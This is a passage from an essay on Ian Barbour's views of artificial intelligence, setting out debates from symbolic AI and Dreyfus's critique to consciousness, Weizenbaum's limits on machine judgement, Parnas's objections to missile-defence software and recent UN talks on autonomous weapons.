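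The companies' own leaders may find it hard to slow down, since a rival could overtake any company that slowed down alone. This resembles Winner's claim that it makes little difference who is nominally in charge. Barbour could reply that a law binding every developer would remove that pressure, at least within one country.

Congress may fail to act for reasons other than lobbying, since people can worry about AI and still vote on the price of food. In 1996 Barbour saw concern about social justice and the environment declining among citizens as well as in Congress, and he was hopeful about the long term but not optimistic about the short term. A federal law limiting the pace of development would be a stronger test than either of the state laws. Strict determinism would be very hard to defend if Congress passed such a law and regulators used it to slow a profitable technology. If no law passed,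 Barbour would still need evidence that lobbying was the reason.

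## Machine intelligence and human judgement

In the preface to his Gifford Lectures, Barbour warns that intelligent computers lead us to see ourselves as "nothing but information processors". Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, compares the effect of computers with that of Copernicus, who put humanity on a planet adrift in space, and of Darwin, who changed our view of human origins. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who were among the best-known critics of artificial intelligence, recall in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* that predictions of intelligent machines came with a "promise or threat" that we would learn to understand ourselves as computers.

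What machines can do, whether they could be persons, and what people should let them decide are separate questions. Performance tests address only the first. A machine might do a task better than any human without being conscious, and consciousness would not guarantee good judgement.

### Rules and networks

Until the 1980s, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first such programs in the 1950s, thought that human thinking was the same kind of process and that it made no difference whether neurons or transistors carried it out. Barbour (1999) notes in *Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Nature* that this view does not have to reduce thought to physics, because information is not reducible to physical laws. But it explains all thought as information processing, so it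 comes close to what he had warned about.

Expert systems were the main commercial products of symbolic AI. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's rules of thumb, and built a program that combined them. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend drugs. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, was the leading promoter of such systems. The New York Review of Books pointed out that he had co-founded two companies that sold AI software.

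Expert systems covered only what someone had thought to write down. In 1984 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave the example of MYCIN, which had no rule saying that the patient had to survive the treatment. For a patient with cholera, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the two weeks were over.

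Neural networks, which had been out of favour since about 1970, returned in the mid-1980s. Barbour describes one that learned to read text aloud. For a symbolic program, someone would write a rule that the letter C sounds like S before E, I or Y and like K elsewhere, then add exceptions such as "cello". A network starts with connections of random strength between many simple units. It produces a sound, a training program compares this with the correct one, and each connection changes slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of corrections, the network pronounces most words properly, although nobody has given it a rule and no single connection contains one.

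### Simon and Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on a body and on a background of common sense that no rules can capture. People learn to ride a bicycle by practice, for instance, not by studying physics. He and his brother Stuart thought people rely less on rules as they improve. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver does it by the sound of the engine and may be unable to say how. If the brothers were right, an engineer who asks experts for their rules will get the ones the experts used as beginners.

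Some people in the field came to agree, including Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated early program that moved blocks in response to English commands. According to Barbour, Winograd later rejected the idea that formal rules could account for understanding and began designing computers to help people communicate with one another.

Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. In mathematics, AI has now gone well beyond the prediction. An early sign came in 2022, when DeepMind's program AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers).

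The ordinary way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. AlphaTensor reduced this to 47 for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1.

Simon was right that machines could do original mathematics. But AlphaTensor relied on a neural network that learned from practice, so Dreyfus was right to doubt that programmers could achieve this by writing down rules. Barbour was wrong to write in 1999 that the potential of learning networks for creative novelty "seems rather limited".

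Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that only a machine with something very like a human brain, body, motives and culture could fully model human intelligence. Barbour thought this might go too far. Robots offer a better test of the claim than mathematics, which depends less on having a body than most subjects do. Suppose engineers let a language model trained mostly on text and images control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. If it could cook a meal there, that would count against Dreyfus, because it would have practical skill without having grown up in a human body. If it could cook only in kitchens like those it had practised in, his claim would look stronger.

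Success at such tasks would not show whether a machine has experiences. Most people are sure that a dog feels pain even though it can't prove a theorem, and hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator feels anything when it multiplies faster than any human. Deciding whether a machine could be a person requires an account of what persons are.

### Barbour's multilevel view of persons

Barbour gave his fullest account in his 1999 article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. The article draws on much research published after his book, including work on emotion and robotics from the mid-1990s.

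Barbour describes a person as a "multilevel psychosomatic unity", meaning a single being who is embodied, feeling, conscious and social. He rejects the idea that a person is a soul lodged in a body, which he thinks Christianity took from Greek philosophy, not from the Bible. He also rejects the materialism of Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and wrote that "you're nothing but a pack of neurons".

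Barbour's alternative is a hierarchy of levels that runs from molecules through neurons and networks to the brain, the whole body and society. Lower levels affect higher ones, as when a drug changes someone's mood, and higher levels also affect lower ones. For example, brain scans show that when people shut their eyes and imagine a scene, the lowest level of the visual system becomes active without any signal from the retina. Barbour compares the relation between levels to chess, where the rules limit the moves but leave a player an immense number to choose from. On this view, people do process information, but it is a mistake to call them "nothing but" information processors, because a description of one level leaves out the others.

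He then compares people with computers in four respects, one of which is embodiment. Perception evolved to guide action. Frogs, for example, have visual neurons that respond only to small dark spots, which helps them catch flies. Computers without bodies lack this connection between perception and action, but robots can have it. A group at MIT was building a humanoid robot called Cog that learned to coordinate its hands and eyes by practising grasping objects. Barbour thinks such robots answer some of Dreyfus's objections, although a robot with a metal body would learn different things from a human.

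Barbour contrasts neurological findings about emotion with the view of the AI researcher Roger Schank, who thought that whether a computer could love had no bearing on whether it could understand. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, for example, had a patient with a tumour at the front of the brain who could describe the appropriate reaction to a violent film but said he could not feel it, and who could no longer make everyday decisions. Damasio's case is good evidence that human beings need emotion to make decisions, but weak evidence about machines, which might reach sensible decisions in some other way. Rosalind Picard, who was designing computers to recognise and express emotion, thought that simulating a feeling was not the same as having one, and did not claim to know whether a computer could ever have one.

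A person's social side takes years to form. Children learn words for their feelings from their parents, and they build an identity from stories that always involve other people. Barbour suggested that robots might be socialised partly "by being fed vast quantities of information", which is close to how companies now train language models on human writing. He doubted this would be enough if Dreyfus was right that understanding requires taking part in a culture.

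Barbour suspects that consciousness requires kinds of organisation, or properties of nerve cells, that silicon systems lack. He lists several differences between brains and computers, but gets one badly wrong when he says the brain has 1,000 trillion neurons. It has about 86 billion. He does not think philosophy can rule out a conscious computer, though experiments might one day do so. Because so little is known about the physical basis of consciousness, he is "willing to leave this question open". He adds that consciousness comes in degrees, in animals and in developing infants, so a conscious computer need not resemble an adult human.

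Barbour concludes that if robots could suffer, people would have a duty to minimise their suffering, as they do with animals, and robots would have responsibilities too. He does not think this threatens human dignity, because such robots "would be more than information processors". In the preface he feared that people would lower their idea of themselves to fit the computer. Here he allows that some future machine might deserve a higher description than "information processor", which he had objected to for humans.

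### Process philosophy

Barbour uses the process philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician and philosopher, to connect these ideas. Whitehead thought the world consisted of events instead of lasting substances. Each event takes in its past and then responds to it, and the response has at least a trace of experience. The experience is negligible in an atom and faint in a cell, but in an animal with a nervous system it becomes something like a mind. A stone has no experience as a whole, because nothing integrates its parts. On this view, mind and brain can affect each other without raising Descartes's puzzle of how two completely different substances could interact.

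Barbour gives three reasons for attributing experience to such simple entities. He thinks the basic categories of a philosophy should apply to everything. He also sees no sharp line between a cell and a human being, either in evolution or in the growth of an embryo. Finally, our own experience is the one natural event each of us knows from the inside, so he thinks it is reasonable to treat simpler events as fainter versions of it.

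Philip Clayton and Arthur Peacocke, two other scholars of science and religion, accepted most of this but thought that simple things had only the potential for experience. On their view, a mind might arise from parts that have no experience, much as water is liquid although no single molecule of it is even slightly liquid. Barbour answers that physical structures such as wings can evolve from other physical structures, but physical terms can't describe subjectivity at all. This will persuade people who already think that experience is unlike anything physical, which is the point in dispute.

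Process philosophy also leaves the question open for computers. It focuses on how a machine is organised, and a computer might turn out to be like a stone, with no experience as a whole, or like an animal, which has such experience. Barbour thought computers were less integrated than organisms, but he gave no way to measure integration, so an engineer could not use his account to tell when a machine was integrated enough to have experience as a whole.

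### Decisions that machines should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people could decide what to entrust to machines without first settling what machines could do. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients, which appalled him.

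In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but he thought no human being should accept the basis for it, because the computer had not lived a human life.

Weizenbaum's position can cause harm. Suppose judges decide 10 cases in 100 wrongly and a machine only 5. Keeping the judges then means 5 more wrong verdicts per 100 cases, and some of these will send innocent people to prison. A defender of Weizenbaum could say that defendants are owed reasons by someone accountable for the verdict, but a person wrongly imprisoned might prefer the machine.

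Barbour's values suggest a compromise that he does not himself propose. Justice is a reason to use whichever method makes fewer errors, and participatory freedom requires that people can challenge decisions about their own lives. A court might use the machine's advice but require a judge to explain and sign each verdict. It would also need some way to inspect the choices that programmers had built into the machine. Barbour's reply to Florman about relying on experts also applies, since whoever controls the machine would need to be subject to social controls.

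### Missile defence and autonomous weapons

In war there may be no time for a person to review a machine's decision. When Barbour was writing, the biggest recent controversy over military computers was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The software-controlled system would have had to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the targets. Jacky writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the Defense Department was also running a separate Strategic Computing Program to apply AI to weapons.

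David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the initiative's advisory panel on computing in June 1985. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and was not opposed to military work. The eight short essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explain why he thought nobody could ever trust the system.

He started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will also hold 11, because small changes in the load have small effects. But a program can work for 10 and 12 and fail at 11, so engineers would have to test every case, and there are far too many. A program that depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion possible combinations, which a computer checking a million per second could test in 13 days. With 80 conditions, the same computer would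 need 38 billion years.

Programmers normally test software under realistic conditions and repair it in use. Parnas recalled that the navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that soldiers in Vietnam drove trucks with debugging notes on the walls. Missile defence allowed neither testing nor repair, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack and the real war might last about an hour. Programmers would also have to make assumptions about decoys they had never seen, and the enemy could change the decoys on the day and destroy parts of the computer network.

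One of the essays explains why Parnas did not expect AI research to help. AI has since made it much easier to write software and to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. This weakens his general case about unreliable programs, but not his point about the enemy, because no one can correctly specify how software should handle a decoy that the enemy has not yet designed.

Supporters of the initiative could reply that a defence need not be perfect to discourage an attack. This is a fair answer to Parnas, but an imperfect defence would not meet Reagan's goal. A system that stopped 95 percent of 5,000 warheads would still let 250 through. The United States never built the system, so nobody found out how well its software would have worked.

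*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* describes an earlier false alarm in which human judgement helped. An early-warning station reported a missile attack on the United States. The Canadian air marshal in command had the report checked, and after 15 to 20 minutes it proved false. The radar had apparently picked up echoes from the moon. A system meant to hit missiles while their engines were still burning would have had only a few minutes to act, too little time for such a check.

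Parnas's argument applies less well to autonomous weapons, such as drones that select their own targets, because armies can test them in the field and repair them between battles. The case for restricting them therefore depends more on Weizenbaum's question. A drone that identified soldiers more accurately than a frightened 19-year-old might kill fewer civilians, but it could also kill someone without any human having decided to kill that particular person.

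Governments have not agreed on an answer. UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with a pledge to hold further discussions aimed at developing new rules within two years. According to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not say whether any rules will be binding. The Associated Press was more pessimistic, reporting in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the effort had "run aground". The three opponents are all major arms producers, as one would expect from Barbour's view of technology as an instrument of power.
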